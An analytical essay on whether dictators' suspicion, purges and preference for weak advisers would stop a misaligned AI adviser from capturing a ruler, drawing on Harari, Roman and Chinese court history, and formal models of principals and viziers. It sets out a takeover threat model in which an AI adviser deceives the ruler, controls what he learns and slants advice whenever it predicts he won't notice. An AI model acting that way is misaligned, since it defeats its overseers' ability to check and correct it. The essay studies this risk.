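# Paranoia, purges and adviser rotation as dictators' defenses against capture by an AI adviser

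## The claim that a single ruler is easy to capture

In a personalist dictatorship, one ruler, rather than a party or an officer corps, controls appointments, policy and the security services. Such rulers have reason to fear the people around them. Many distrust their advisers and often choose weak ones, purge officials, move them from post to post, and keep several intelligence services that watch one another. Political scientists call many of these habits coup-proofing, meaning measures that make a coup by insiders harder to organise or less likely to succeed.

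Dictators' habits of distrusting, purging and rotating advisers bear on an argument by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy because it would have to win over so few people. The worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. Such a system would most likely get its chance as an adviser that a ruler or his office consults for information, assessments or recommendations.

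How easy it is to "take over" a single ruler depends largely on whether the phrase means overthrow or capture. A ruler who is overthrown loses office, usually in a coup by insiders, while capture leaves him in office but makes his decisions serve an adviser's aims. Coup-proofing developed as a defence against overthrow, but Harari's warning is mainly about capture.

### Harari's argument

Harari makes the argument briefly in an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024), SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He begins with centralized states such as the Soviet Union, which he says worked worse than dispersed ones such as the United States because officials at the centre could not analyse all the information efficiently. AI systems might be able to, which gives a dictator a strong reason to install them where all the information comes together.

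He argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and non-governmental organisations. In a highly centralized system, no such body is strong enough to block the ruler, so the AI "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual".

This comparison is based only on how many people the AI must win over, but the conclusion also depends on how hard each of them is to win over. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has an even chance of deceiving each of three independent institutions and must deceive all three. It would succeed one time in eight, more often than against a lone ruler whom it could deceive only one time in ten.

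Harari regards a ruler's paranoia as a weakness that an AI could exploit. In a passage of *Nexus* reproduced in katxwoods's Reddit post *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*, he writes that an AI's easiest route to power is to ingratiate itself with "some paranoid Tiberius". According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, the book's tenth chapter gives other reasons why a dictator may be easy to capture. Totalitarian regimes already treat their leader as infallible and may extend the same faith to a machine. They also often lack institutions that catch errors, and a dictator who built such institutions to oversee AI would limit his own power.

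An earlier version of the argument gives trust a larger role. In *Viral Alarm*, Barmé (2020) published the transcript of a June 2020 conversation between Harari and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Harari imagined the Chinese Communist Party letting an algorithm that tracks all 80 million members appoint its lower-ranking officials. Soon nobody in the party understands why the algorithm promotes one person over another, and if the Politburo later becomes alarmed, the algorithm has already filled the ranks below it. Nobody loses office, so this is a case of capture. The AI has to convince only "a handful of people", and the one thing missing, Harari said, is enough trust in the algorithm among those at the top.

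The objection to Harari also concerns trust. A ruler who expects betrayal trusts sparingly. He assumes that advisers slant what they tell him, checks one against another, and removes those who become indispensable. A ruler who has survived for years in such a regime may be harder to capture than an elected politician who takes briefings in good faith. "Paranoia" here means this habitual suspicion, not a clinical diagnosis. The suspicion is often well founded. In the Colpus dataset of coups, serving members of the security forces took part in over 96 percent of attempts since 1946.

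Harari told SpotMedia that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, who might overthrow them or turn them into puppets. He infers that an AI could do the same. His critics can infer from the same history that rulers have learned to protect themselves. Who is right depends on whether those precautions stop subordinates from controlling rulers or only from overthrowing them.

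Some reviewers reject the argument at an earlier step because, they say, an AI has no aims of its own. The reviewer in barcelona.cat's *Nexus* writes that Harari credits AI with an agency and intent it lacks, since even an advanced system depends on goals that humans set. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, Harari maintains that AI is an agent and not a tool. The argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because a goal set by humans is enough. Harari gives the example of Facebook in Myanmar in 2016–17, where the company gave its algorithms the goal of making people spend more time on the platform. By trial and error, the algorithms arrived at hate and outrage as the easiest means. According to the internal research he cites, the platform auto-played 53 percent of all videos that people watched there. The parallel is loose because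 Facebook's algorithms influenced a mass audience, not a head of state, but an AI adviser with the goal of keeping a ruler satisfied could also steer him badly without wanting power.

### How fear of a coup concentrates power

Personal rule is a matter of degree. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built an index of it from eight observable items. Four concern the security forces:

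- the ruler personally controls the security apparatus;
- he has created a paramilitary force or presidential guard loyal only to him;
- he promotes officers for loyalty, drawing on his own ethnic, tribal, regional or partisan group;
- his regime arrests or kills officers from other groups without trial.

The other four concern civilian power:

- he alone controls appointments to high office;
- he has created a party to support him;
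- he alone chooses that party's executive committee;
- the committee is absent or merely approves his decisions.

A statistical model combines the items into a score between 0 (no personalism) and 1 (the maximum).

Several of these items, such as a loyal guard and a purged officer corps, raise a ruler's score and also protect him from coups. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 with a group of young officers and chaired a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council. After some of its members organised a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five, abolished it in 1977, and began to bring members of his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive security posts. The plot gave him both a reason to distrust his colleagues and an opportunity to remove them. This matters for Harari's argument because a ruler who protects himself this way also removes people who could have contradicted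 a bad adviser.

### Tiberius and Sejanus

Tiberius, the emperor Harari refers to, ruled Rome from 14 to 37 CE. The subordinate who came closest to making him a puppet was Lucius Aelius Sejanus, commander of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops in the capital. In *The Annals*, Tacitus describes Tiberius as secretive with everyone else but unguarded with Sejanus. Sejanus gathered the Guard's scattered cohorts into one camp and picked their officers himself. He also gave offices and provinces to his supporters, and Tiberius readily agreed. The emperor's son Drusus complained openly about Sejanus, who, by Tacitus's account, had him poisoned in 23 CE, a crime that was not discovered until eight years later.

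Sejanus then urged Tiberius to live away from Rome. Tacitus explains, in a chapter reprinted by Classical Wisdom, that Sejanus would then control access to the emperor, and that most letters, which soldiers carried, would pass through his hands. Tiberius did leave and settled on Capri, and Cassius Dio reports in book 58 of his *Roman History* that he never returned to the city. Cassius Dio also writes that Sejanus made such close friends of the emperor's associates that they reported to him, and that before long Sejanus seemed to be the emperor and Tiberius "a kind of island potentate".

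Suspicion did not prevent any of this. In another chapter that Classical Wisdom reprints, Tacitus mentions Tiberius's "rash proneness to suspect and to believe", which Sejanus had encouraged. Tiberius distrusted most people, but he believed Sejanus about whom to distrust.

Tacitus also supplies evidence for the other side. He repeats a rumour that Sejanus warned Tiberius of poison in the first cup at his son Drusus's table, and that Tiberius passed the cup to Drusus, who drank it and died. Tacitus rejects the story, arguing that a man of Tiberius's experience would have tortured the slave who brought the poison and looked for the traitor before he acted. This is close to the modern objection to Harari that suspicious rulers check what they are told.

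Tiberius did eventually move against Sejanus. According to Cassius Dio, he feared that the senators and others might declare Sejanus emperor outright, and he hid his intentions while he tested the loyalties of Sejanus and of the Romans in general. In 31 CE he sent the Senate a long letter that mixed other business with mild criticism of Sejanus and asked only at the end that he be kept under guard. Dio explains that Tiberius did not dare to order an execution openly because he feared a disturbance. Sejanus died anyway, and Dio records that trials of his relatives and associates followed.

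The evidence is limited. Tacitus wrote some eighty years after these events and Cassius Dio about a century after that, and Tacitus concedes that people were ready to believe Sejanus capable of any crime. But if their outline of events is right, Tiberius put up with Sejanus steering him for years and acted when he saw him as a rival for the throne.

### Holding office without deciding

Economists have terms for the position Tiberius was in. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if he is much better informed and his objectives are not too far from hers, she will refrain, and he will have real authority.

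Their model makes the condition exact. Let *E* be the probability that the ruler informs himself about a question, *e* the probability that his adviser does, and *B* the value to the ruler of the option he would choose if he knew everything. Let *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, stand for how far their interests agree: if the adviser's favourite option goes ahead, the ruler can expect *αB*. Before subtracting the cost of his own inquiries, the ruler's expected gain is

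*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The first term covers the questions the ruler has studied and decides for himself. The second covers those on which only the adviser is informed, where the ruler approves the adviser's proposal. The adviser therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the ruler is informed on one question in ten and the adviser on nine in ten, the adviser prevails in 81 percent of decisions. If the ruler is informed on half, the figure falls to 45 percent. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority, and a ruler who keeps every decision for himself is overloaded and often has to decide quickly.

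Mild suspicion changes little in this model. The uninformed ruler approves the proposal whenever *α* is above zero, even if he thinks the adviser is largely self-serving, because his alternatives are to do nothing or to choose blindly. He refuses only if he believes the advice would leave him worse off than inaction. However, the model assumes that the ruler knows *α* and has only one adviser. He might badly overestimate how far a misaligned AI's aims agree with his, and with several advisers he could compare proposals.

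### The four steps of capture

For an adviser to capture a ruler, four things have to happen:

1. **Access.** The adviser reaches the ruler, directly or through the people who brief him.
2. **Belief.** The ruler accepts what the adviser tells him.
3. **Orders.** The ruler turns the advice into decisions that others carry out.
4. **Retention.** The ruler does not remove the adviser.

Sejanus managed all four for several years and then failed at retention. A habit such as purging or rotating advisers protects a ruler from capture only if it blocks at least one of the four.

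An AI adviser would start with some advantages. Rulers have a reason to give it access, because it is useful for reading more than any official can. It is less certain that a ruler would believe it, and a preference for weak advisers over able ones could work against it. Harari also passes over the difficulty of getting orders carried out. Aghion and Tirole observe that even a country's president controls only a small number of the decisions its executive branch makes, and a dictator's officials can likewise delay or dilute his orders. An AI that captured him would gain only the powers he actually exercises. In a personalist regime those are extensive and include control over appointments and the security services, but they don't amount to control of the whole state.

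Capture differs most from a coup in retention. Plotters need accomplices, soldiers and a date, and each gives an informer something to report. An adviser who merely steers the ruler does nothing on any given day that looks different from giving advice. Tiberius moved against Sejanus when he feared that others would proclaim Sejanus emperor, but nobody is likely to proclaim an AI system emperor.

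## Choosing advisers who cannot take power

A ruler can lower the risk of a rival like Sejanus by appointing an adviser whom nobody would accept as his replacement. Many dictators have picked mediocre people for this reason. Several monarchies went further and relied on eunuchs, castrated men whom custom kept off the throne.

### The vizier's bribe

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why a mediocre adviser can be safer than a talented one. They use "vizier", the title of the chief minister in many Islamic states, for any powerful subordinate. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls theirs the first model of the loyalty–competence trade-off in autocracies, in which a ruler chooses between an able adviser who may betray him and a weaker one who is less likely to.

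The model has three players: a dictator, his vizier and an enemy who wants the dictator's place. In simplified form it runs as follows.

1. The dictator appoints a vizier of competence *θ*, a number from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and promises him a wage *w_f* for staying faithful.
2. An enemy appears. With probability *q* he is strong, and a plot that the vizier joins will succeed. Otherwise he is weak, and the plot will fail.
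3. The vizier receives a signal of the enemy's strength. A strong enemy always looks strong. A weak one looks weak with probability *θ*, but with probability 1 − *θ* he looks strong too.
4. The enemy offers the vizier a bribe worth *B*.
5. The vizier accepts or refuses. If he joins a strong enemy, the dictator falls and the vizier collects *B*. If he joins a weak one, the dictator survives and punishes him, which leaves him with *w_b*.

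A vizier who sees a weak enemy refuses. One who sees a strong enemy has to consider that the signal may be wrong, and he stays loyal as long as

*B* ≤ *w_f* + (1 − *θ*)((1 − *q*)/*q*)(*w_f* − *w_b*).

The first term on the right is the wage he gives up by changing sides. The second is the extra deterrent that comes from his own poor judgement. It grows with the chance that he mistakes a weak enemy for a strong one (1 − *θ*), with the number of weak enemies for every strong one ((1 − *q*)/*q*), and with what he would lose if a betrayal failed (*w_f* − *w_b*).

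Suppose the wage is 10, a failed traitor is left with 0, and half of all enemies are strong. A fully competent vizier (*θ* = 1) never misreads an enemy, so he stays loyal only up to a bribe of 10. A vizier with *θ* = 0.5 who sees a strong enemy knows that one time in three the enemy is really weak, and he holds out up to 15. A vizier with *θ* = 0 learns nothing from the signal and stays loyal up to 20. The limits change with the share of enemies who are strong:

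| Competence of the vizier | One enemy in five is strong | Half are strong | Four in five are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *θ* = 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 11.25 |
| *θ* = 0 | 50 | 20 | 12.5 |

A ruler gains the most protection from choosing a mediocre vizier when most plots are hopeless, because a vizier who can't tell good plots from bad ones would probably fail if he joined one. If most enemies are strong, a poor judge of plots is nearly as easy to bribe as a good one.

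The ruler also has to pay a more competent vizier more to keep him loyal. A fully competent vizier who is offered a bribe of 15 needs a wage of 15. If half of all enemies are strong and a failed traitor is left with nothing, a wage of 10 is enough for a vizier with competence *θ* = 0.5, and 7.5 is enough for one with *θ* = 0.

Harsher punishment does not close this gap, because it deters only the viziers who might misjudge a plot's chances. If the payoff from a failed plot falls from 0 to −10, the least competent vizier's limit rises from 20 to 30 and the middle vizier's from 15 to 20. The fully competent vizier's limit stays at 10, since he never joins a plot that fails. Egorov and Sonin add that a dictator cannot credibly promise failed plotters anything milder than death, and offer this as one reason democracies tend to have more talented people in government.

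### What the evidence for the trade-off looks like

Sonin explains the argument for a general audience in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, published in The Moscow Times. Competent subordinates, he writes, notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides sooner. A leader values loyalty more when his position is insecure and when he fears what will happen to him out of office. Sonin's historical example is Hitler, who replaced professional commanders with old associates from the Nazi Party in the last months of the war. His other examples come from Vladimir Putin's Russia and include election commissioners who didn't know basic statistics and a press secretary who sent the president into news conferences badly prepared.

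Sonin calls the model a "toy model", good for showing roughly how things work but often useless for precise estimates. His Russian cases fit it, but they would also fit simple patronage, in which a ruler gives posts to friends without any thought of coups. A more telling observation is that several ministers spoke publicly against the "anti-Magnitsky act" while members of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, kept silent. Sonin attributes the difference to the ministers' greater responsibility. An incompetent minister does a ruler more harm than an ignorant member of parliament does.

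Egorov and Sonin also look at the schooling of senior officers in the NKVD, Stalin's security police, though they call evidence of this kind anecdotal. Successive chiefs of the security police had less and less schooling until late 1938. Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, who headed the NKVD's predecessor until his death in 1934, had a law degree. Genrikh Yagoda, who ran the NKVD until 1936, had a secondary education. Nikolai Yezhov, who ran it through the mass arrests of 1937–38, had not finished primary school. The trend reversed under Lavrenty Beria, who replaced Yezhov in late 1938. Beria had trained as a building technician, and the officers who came in under him had on average more schooling than the ones they replaced.

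Such figures are also hard to read as evidence of which subordinates Stalin preferred. Petrov (2001) observes in *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953* that several generations of officials passed through the NKVD between 1934 and 1941. With turnover that high, the officials' schooling reflects who had just been arrested and who was available to replace them. Schooling is also a poor measure of *θ*. Yezhov, for example, had very little but organised arrests across the whole Soviet Union.

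Alexei Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reached a similar result in a different way. In his model, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also carries out some other task, such as running the economy. Competence affects only the second task. A subordinate who loses his post when the dictator falls may find another under the next one. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, probably because they have less to hope for from a new dictator.

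Dictators who care about economic results therefore hire abler people and lose power sooner. Those who give more weight to the future, or who gain little from competence, hire less able people and last longer, so long tenures do not go with better economic performance. Long survival is also weak evidence that a suspicious ruler sees through the people who brief him. In Zakharov's model, a ruler who has held power for thirty years may have lasted because his subordinates had nowhere else to go, and they may still serve him badly.

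### When the adviser himself is the threat

In Egorov and Sonin's model, an outsider wants the throne and the vizier only decides whether to help him. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a theory in which the vizier may seize power himself. Their ruler can also choose not to have a vizier. He meets a candidate of random competence and decides whether to recruit him. The game also repeats, so a vizier who wins a coup becomes the ruler and faces the same decision about a vizier of his own.

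No court will enforce the promises between a ruler and his agent. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that an agent whom the ruler cheats can't safely resign, because the ruler may treat resignation as a betrayal and imprison or kill him. Often the agent's only alternative to obedience is a coup, and the threat of one makes the ruler keep his promises. A later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), gives two reasons to fear a competent agent. He is more likely to win a coup, and he has more to gain from one because, once in power, he would be better at preventing the next.

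Gehlbach names the three resulting patterns after historical rulers. Under the Idi Amin Principle, the ruler has no regular right-hand man. Amin governed Uganda for eight years and often served as his own minister of defence. A ruler goes without a right-hand man when he is too incompetent to trust that he would win a contest for power, so any agent would demand a larger share of the spoils than his help is worth. He also does so when the spoils are so large that they would tempt anyone.

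Under the Molotov Principle, the ruler recruits an agent who is neither too incompetent nor too competent. Vyacheslav Molotov served Stalin for decades. Trotsky called him "mediocrity personified", which Gehlbach thinks unfair, though Molotov was less able than Trotsky. The Atatürk Principle describes an able ruler who can risk employing an able agent. For most of his fifteen years in power, Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat who succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptional because they need the right agent to come along at the right time.

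The theory is unpublished, and its examples, one famous pair of men for each type, illustrate it but don't test it. Its account of who rules alone is still useful here. Harari's "single paranoid individual" sounds like an Amin, a man with no trusted adviser who could capture him. If the theory is right, such a ruler keeps advisers away because he fears losing a fight with them. He would not have that fear of an adviser who could not fight him for the throne.

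### Servants barred from the throne

Court eunuchs came close to being advisers who could not take power. Xenophon explains the reasoning in the *Cyropaedia*, his partly fictional biography of the Persian king Cyrus, written in the fourth century BCE. Cyrus wants guards for when he is most exposed, while eating and sleeping. He reasons that a man with a wife and children will always love them more than his king. A eunuch has no wife or children, other people despise him, and he needs a powerful master to protect him. Cyrus answers the objection that castration makes men weak by saying that gelded horses stop biting but still carry their riders in war.

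In *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978), Keith Hopkins, a sociologist and historian of Rome, explained why later Roman emperors relied on eunuchs. From the fourth century, emperors lived behind elaborate ceremony as semi-divine figures, and few people could speak to them. The emperors needed information and contacts from outside, but the aristocrats who could have supplied these were also their natural rivals. Eunuchs provided these instead. Most had come to the court as slaves from beyond the frontier, so they had no family connections in the aristocracy, and their castration and origins kept them from joining it. They also drew the hatred that subjects might otherwise have directed at the emperor.

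Hopkins argues that eunuchs held influence through too many reigns for the weakness of a few emperors to explain it. He attributes their influence to the position of a ruler who had absolute power and was isolated. In *The History of Government from the Earliest Times* (1997), S. E. Finer uses the name "Palace" for states in which one person makes the decisions. Eunuchs served in the governments of several such states, including the Roman, Byzantine and Chinese empires.

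In Egorov and Sonin's model, a eunuch was easy to keep loyal. An enemy could offer him money, but a new emperor with his own household had little use for the old one's chamberlain, so the value of *B* was low. He also depended on his master for protection, so his *w_b* was very poor. In Gehlbach's terms, the ruler could choose a eunuch as able as he liked, because the eunuch would not become the next ruler. The Byzantine emperor Justinian gave the eunuch Narses the army that completed the conquest of Italy in the 550s, a command that might have made another successful general a candidate for the throne.

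Excluding eunuchs from the throne did not always keep their families off it. A eunuch had no sons, but he might have brothers and nephews. John the Orphanotrophos, a eunuch who managed the Byzantine court's business, helped his brother to the throne as Michael IV in 1034 and later arranged for a nephew to succeed Michael. In China, eunuchs of the later Han dynasty could adopt heirs. One of them, Cao Teng, adopted a son who became the father of the warlord Cao Cao. Cao Cao's heir deposed the last Han emperor in 220 CE.

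### How eunuchs came to control emperors

The Roman emperor Constantius II ruled from 337 to 361, and for most of that time his grand chamberlain was a eunuch named Eusebius. The historian Ammianus Marcellinus joked that Constantius had a good deal of influence with Eusebius. Cassius Dio had similarly reversed the roles of master and servant in describing Tiberius and Sejanus.

According to Ammianus, Constantius was deeply afraid of usurpers, and Eusebius and his allies influenced him by supplying suspects. In 354 they encouraged his distrust of his cousin Gallus, who governed the eastern provinces as his deputy. Constantius recalled Gallus, Eusebius helped interrogate him, and the emperor ordered his execution. The church historian Philostorgius adds that Constantius then sent a reprieve, but that Eusebius and his circle persuaded the messenger to arrive too late.

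Ursicinus, one of the most experienced generals in the East, suffered a milder version of the same treatment. After the Persians captured the fortress city of Amida in 359, two officials investigated its loss. Ammianus writes that they avoided the real causes for fear of offending Eusebius, and that Constantius dismissed Ursicinus when he complained. Ammianus had served on Ursicinus's staff and hated Eusebius, so his account is partisan. Even allowing for that bias, it includes three of the four steps of capture (access, belief and orders). Eusebius kept his post until Constantius died.

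Eusebius never supported a rival to Constantius in this story. He was loyal in the sense used in Egorov and Sonin's model, because no enemy bought him. Constantius had chosen a man who would not betray him to a usurper, but Eusebius used the emperor's fear of usurpers to decide whom the emperor removed.

Michael Dalby and Robert Somers, in their chapters of *The Cambridge History of China* (1979), describe what happened when China's late Tang court also gave such servants soldiers. A general's rebellion nearly destroyed the dynasty in the 750s, and mutinous troops drove Emperor Dezong from his capital in 783. Dezong then put the main palace army under eunuch commanders. This made sense as a defence against coups, since a eunuch general could not found a dynasty.

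Eunuchs could not take the throne themselves, but over the following decades they learned that they could replace an emperor with another member of his family. Contemporaries believed that a eunuch murdered Emperor Xianzong in 820. Eunuchs killed his grandson Jingzong a few years later, and eunuch commanders helped choose most of the emperors who followed.

Emperor Wenzong knew that the palace eunuchs controlled him, and he tried to break free. In 835 his officials reported that sweet dew, a lucky omen, had fallen on a tree in a palace courtyard, and they invited the leading eunuchs to inspect it. Soldiers were waiting there to kill them. By the traditional account, a gust of wind lifted a curtain and exposed the armed men. The eunuchs ran back, seized the emperor and sent out their troops, who killed more than a thousand people, including the chief ministers. Wenzong reportedly said later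 that powerful lords had controlled the last rulers of earlier dynasties, while his own household slaves controlled him.

The eunuch who led the reprisals, Qiu Shiliang, retired in 843. Traditional histories report that he advised his younger colleagues never to leave an emperor with free time. They should keep him busy with new amusements and, above all, away from books and scholars, because an emperor who learned how earlier dynasties fell would grow anxious and stop trusting his eunuchs. Scholars who disliked eunuchs may have invented the speech, but it describes a method that needs no army, which is to keep the ruler from informing himself. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the advice was to keep *E* low, where *E* is the probability that the superior studies a question for himself.

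The founder of the Ming dynasty, who reigned from 1368 to 1398, knew this history and tried to prevent a repeat. He ordered eunuchs to stay out of government (Shih-shan Henry Tsai, *The Eunuchs in the Ming Dynasty*, 1996). He was just as suspicious of able ministers. In 1380 he executed his chancellor for treason, abolished the office and took over its work. According to a much-repeated tally, he received 1,660 documents raising 3,391 separate matters in eight days of 1384.

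His successors could not keep this up. They had scholars draft replies to the incoming papers, and palace eunuchs came to copy out the emperor's approval in red ink. An emperor who did not read the papers left the decision to whoever wrote the approval. By removing a powerful minister, the founder had created a workload that later emperors passed on to servants who looked harmless.

Wei Zhongxian was the most notorious of these servants, and John Dardess's *Blood and History in China* (2002) covers his years in power in detail. He rose under the Tianqi emperor, who came to the throne in 1620 at about fourteen. Wei gained access to the emperor through his alliance with the emperor's former nurse. The emperor loved carpentry, and the story goes that Wei brought him state papers when he was absorbed in his workshop, and that the emperor told Wei to deal with them. Wei also ran the Eastern Depot,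 a secret police force under eunuch control.

In 1624 an official named Yang Lian sent the emperor a memorial accusing Wei of twenty-four crimes. According to the official history of the Ming, the emperor had a senior eunuch read it aloud, and the eunuch, an ally of Wei, left out the most damaging passages. The emperor reprimanded Yang, who died in prison the next year as Wei's police destroyed the group of officials around him.

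According to tradition, Wei could barely read. Whatever *θ* measures, he would have scored low on any test of learning or statecraft, yet he gained more real authority than any minister of his time. Handling a particular emperor takes different skills from governing an empire, so a ruler who chooses a weak administrator may still get someone good at flattery, timing, or controlling who enters the room.

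Most of these eunuchs came to violent ends, but successors or generals ended their power, not the rulers they served. Constantius kept Eusebius to the last, and a tribunal set up by his successor, Julian, condemned the chamberlain to death. The Tianqi emperor died in 1627 with Wei still in favour. His brother succeeded him and sent Wei into exile, and Wei hanged himself on the way. In the late Tang, the warlord Zhu Wen had the palace eunuchs massacred in 903, killed the emperor the following year, and took the throne in 907. Similarly, in 189, troops under the general Yuan Shao killed some two thousand eunuchs and their supposed associates, and within days another general controlled the Han court.

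One captured ruler did remove his eunuch in time. Liu Jin dominated the government of the Ming emperor Zhengde from about 1506, and officials protested in vain. In 1510 a rival eunuch, Zhang Yong, accused Liu of planning a rebellion. The emperor at first meant only to send Liu away, but had him executed after a search of his house turned up weapons. Like Tiberius, Zhengde put up with being steered and acted when he saw evidence of a plot to overthrow him.

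These histories somewhat exaggerate the danger. Most of the Chinese record was written by scholar-officials, who competed with eunuchs for the emperor's attention and had no reason to write about those who served quietly for decades. Nobody knows what share of trusted eunuchs came to control their masters. But the cases do show that all four steps of capture remain possible when an adviser is barred from the throne. The bar may even make the last step easier, because a ruler who is watching for rivals overlooks a servant who can't become one.

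### An adviser that no enemy can bribe

An AI adviser looks like the logical end of this search. It cannot take the throne, has no brothers or adopted sons, and does not want a province or a pension. Egorov and Sonin do not discuss AI, and neither do the abstracts of the relational theory, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

If such a system replaces the vizier and nothing an enemy can offer would sway it, the effective value of *B* is zero, and the loyalty condition holds however competent the system is. The ruler then has no reason to prefer a mediocre vizier, so in the model his best choice is the most capable system available.

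The relational theory supports the same conclusion and suggests which rulers would gain the most. A ruler like Amin governs alone because any agent good enough to be useful might also be able to take power from him. An AI adviser that can't take power would remove that risk. Under the theory, able agents should work mainly for able rulers, but such a system would give even a very incompetent ruler a very competent adviser. He would also be the ruler least able to judge its advice. If leaders come to rely on these systems more heavily than the few who already consult them, suspicious rulers who govern alone may be the most eager to use them, although Harari's critics count on such rulers to resist.

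All of this assumes that nobody can buy off the system, but an enemy can bribe or threaten the people who build it, host it, update it and decide what data it receives. If the supplier is a foreign company, its own government may also have an interest in what the ruler hears. The position of these people is roughly that of John the Orphanotrophos's relatives, who could profit from the throne even though he could not.

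The inference fails altogether if the system has aims of its own. A misaligned adviser needs no bribe, because it gains whenever the ruler decides a question its way. To adapt the vizier model to this case, let *v* be the value to the adviser of steering a decision. Let *q* now be the probability that the ruler would fail to notice, and *θ* the adviser's skill at telling when he would notice. Let *w_f* be the value to the adviser of keeping the ruler's confidence, and *w_b* the value of what it has left if the ruler catches it.

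One thing changes. The vizier who joins a successful plot gives up his wage in exchange for the bribe, but an adviser who steers the ruler successfully keeps its place and gets its way as well. The wage therefore drops out as a separate term, and the adviser gives honest advice only as long as

*v* ≤ (1 − *θ*)((1 − *q*)/*q*)(*w_f* − *w_b*).

With the same numbers as before (*w_f* = 10, *w_b* = 0, *q* = 0.5), the least competent adviser stays honest unless it stands to gain more than 10. The limit is 5 for an adviser with *θ* = 0.5 and 0 for a fully competent one, so a fully competent adviser will steer the ruler for any gain whenever it sees that he would not notice. In the original model, each limit was higher by 10, the full value of the wage.

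The arithmetic applies to people too, and it fits Eusebius better than the original does. Good pay and a comfortable position give an adviser a reason not to join a coup, but they do much less to stop him from slanting his advice, because he risks losing them only if he misjudges his master. Punishment again works only on advisers who misjudge. A ruler's threat to switch off a system that deceives him deters it only to the extent that it is bad at predicting when he will find out.

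So the old preference for mediocre advisers makes sense again when the adviser is a misaligned AI. A ruler could deliberately choose a system too weak to model him well or to tell which of its claims he is likely to check. Its advice would be worse, as a weak minister's is. He would also have to know how capable the system really is. The vizier model assumes that the dictator can observe *θ* when he makes the appointment, but testing an AI adviser on economic forecasts or military planning would reveal little about its skill at handling him, just as an examination in the classics would have revealed little about Wei Zhongxian's skill at handling his emperor.

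A ruler's choice of human subordinates also affects how well he can check a machine. He needs officials who know the subject well enough to notice when its forecast is wrong or its summary omits a passage, and who are willing to tell him. Sonin thought Putin was visibly tired of the poor information, and sometimes the lies, that his own staff gave him. A ruler in that position has a strong motive to turn to an AI system that answers quickly and seems better informed than his staff. But because he appointed people too weak to threaten him, few of them could tell him when the system misleads him.

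## Purges: when they happen and whom they remove

A ruler who has chosen an adviser badly can still get rid of him. In a purge, the ruler dismisses, imprisons, exiles or executes members of the ruling group he thinks are disloyal or dangerous. This takes away the offices, soldiers and contacts that a plotter would need, and it frightens the people who remain. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) describes how Saddam Hussein used to announce the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty and have them executed in front of their colleagues.

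Purging could block retention, the last of the four steps of capture, but only if rulers purge the people who steer them as well as the people who might overthrow them.

### Rulers purge when they can afford to

The people a ruler most wants to remove can often fight back. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters in the army refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had arrested Sharif and seized the main state buildings.

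Sudduth asks why any ruler under threat would take such a risk, and answers with a model of two periods. Let *p₁* be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and *p₂* the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler leaves his officers alone. A purge of severity *c* cuts the later chance to *p₂*/(1 + *c*), but only after a delay, because dismissed officers keep their friends and followers for a while. The officers compare their chances now with their chances later. They put up with the purge as long as waiting is no worse for them, so the harshest purge the ruler can risk is

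*c* = *p₂*/*p₁* − 1.

If a coup would succeed one time in ten today and three times in ten next year, the dictator can purge as far as *c* = 2, which brings next year's chance back down to one in ten. If the officers are already as strong today as they will ever be, any purge provokes a coup. The purge must also be worthwhile to him, so he purges only when what he loses by it, *k*, is no greater than *V*(*p₂* − *p₁*), where *V* is the value of power to whoever holds it after a coup.

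The model therefore predicts that rulers purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, although they need a purge most when it is high. Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and found at least one military purge in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Rulers who took power in a coup have shown how many armed men support them, which discourages new plots until that information goes out of date. They were less likely than other rulers to fall to a coup in their first two years or so, and more likely to purge in their first five. More generally, the further a ruler's coup risk fell below the usual level for his country, the more likely he was to purge and the higher the rank of the officers he removed. Sudduth estimated that risk from factors such as economic growth and military spending, so this part of the evidence is indirect.

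A failed coup also gives the ruler an opportunity to purge, as it did for Gaddafi in 1975. In *The Morning After*, a summary of their research on the JOP Blog, Laure Bokobza and four colleagues point out that a dictator is then insecure because someone tried to remove him, but also unusually strong because the attempt failed.

Purges are common in all parts of the world. Sudduth's later, larger dataset, Military Purges in Dictatorships, covers 566 leaders in 116 countries from 1965 to 2005 and lists 1,007 purges. *Purging Militaries*, the 2021 article that introduced it, reports that the yearly probability of a military purge ranged only from 0.18 in Latin America to 0.26 in sub-Saharan Africa. These figures are higher than the earlier ones partly because the new dataset includes dismissals for incompetence or crime, marked as such, since rulers often use those reasons as a pretext. Most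 leaders never arrested, jailed or killed officers, but a few did so repeatedly.

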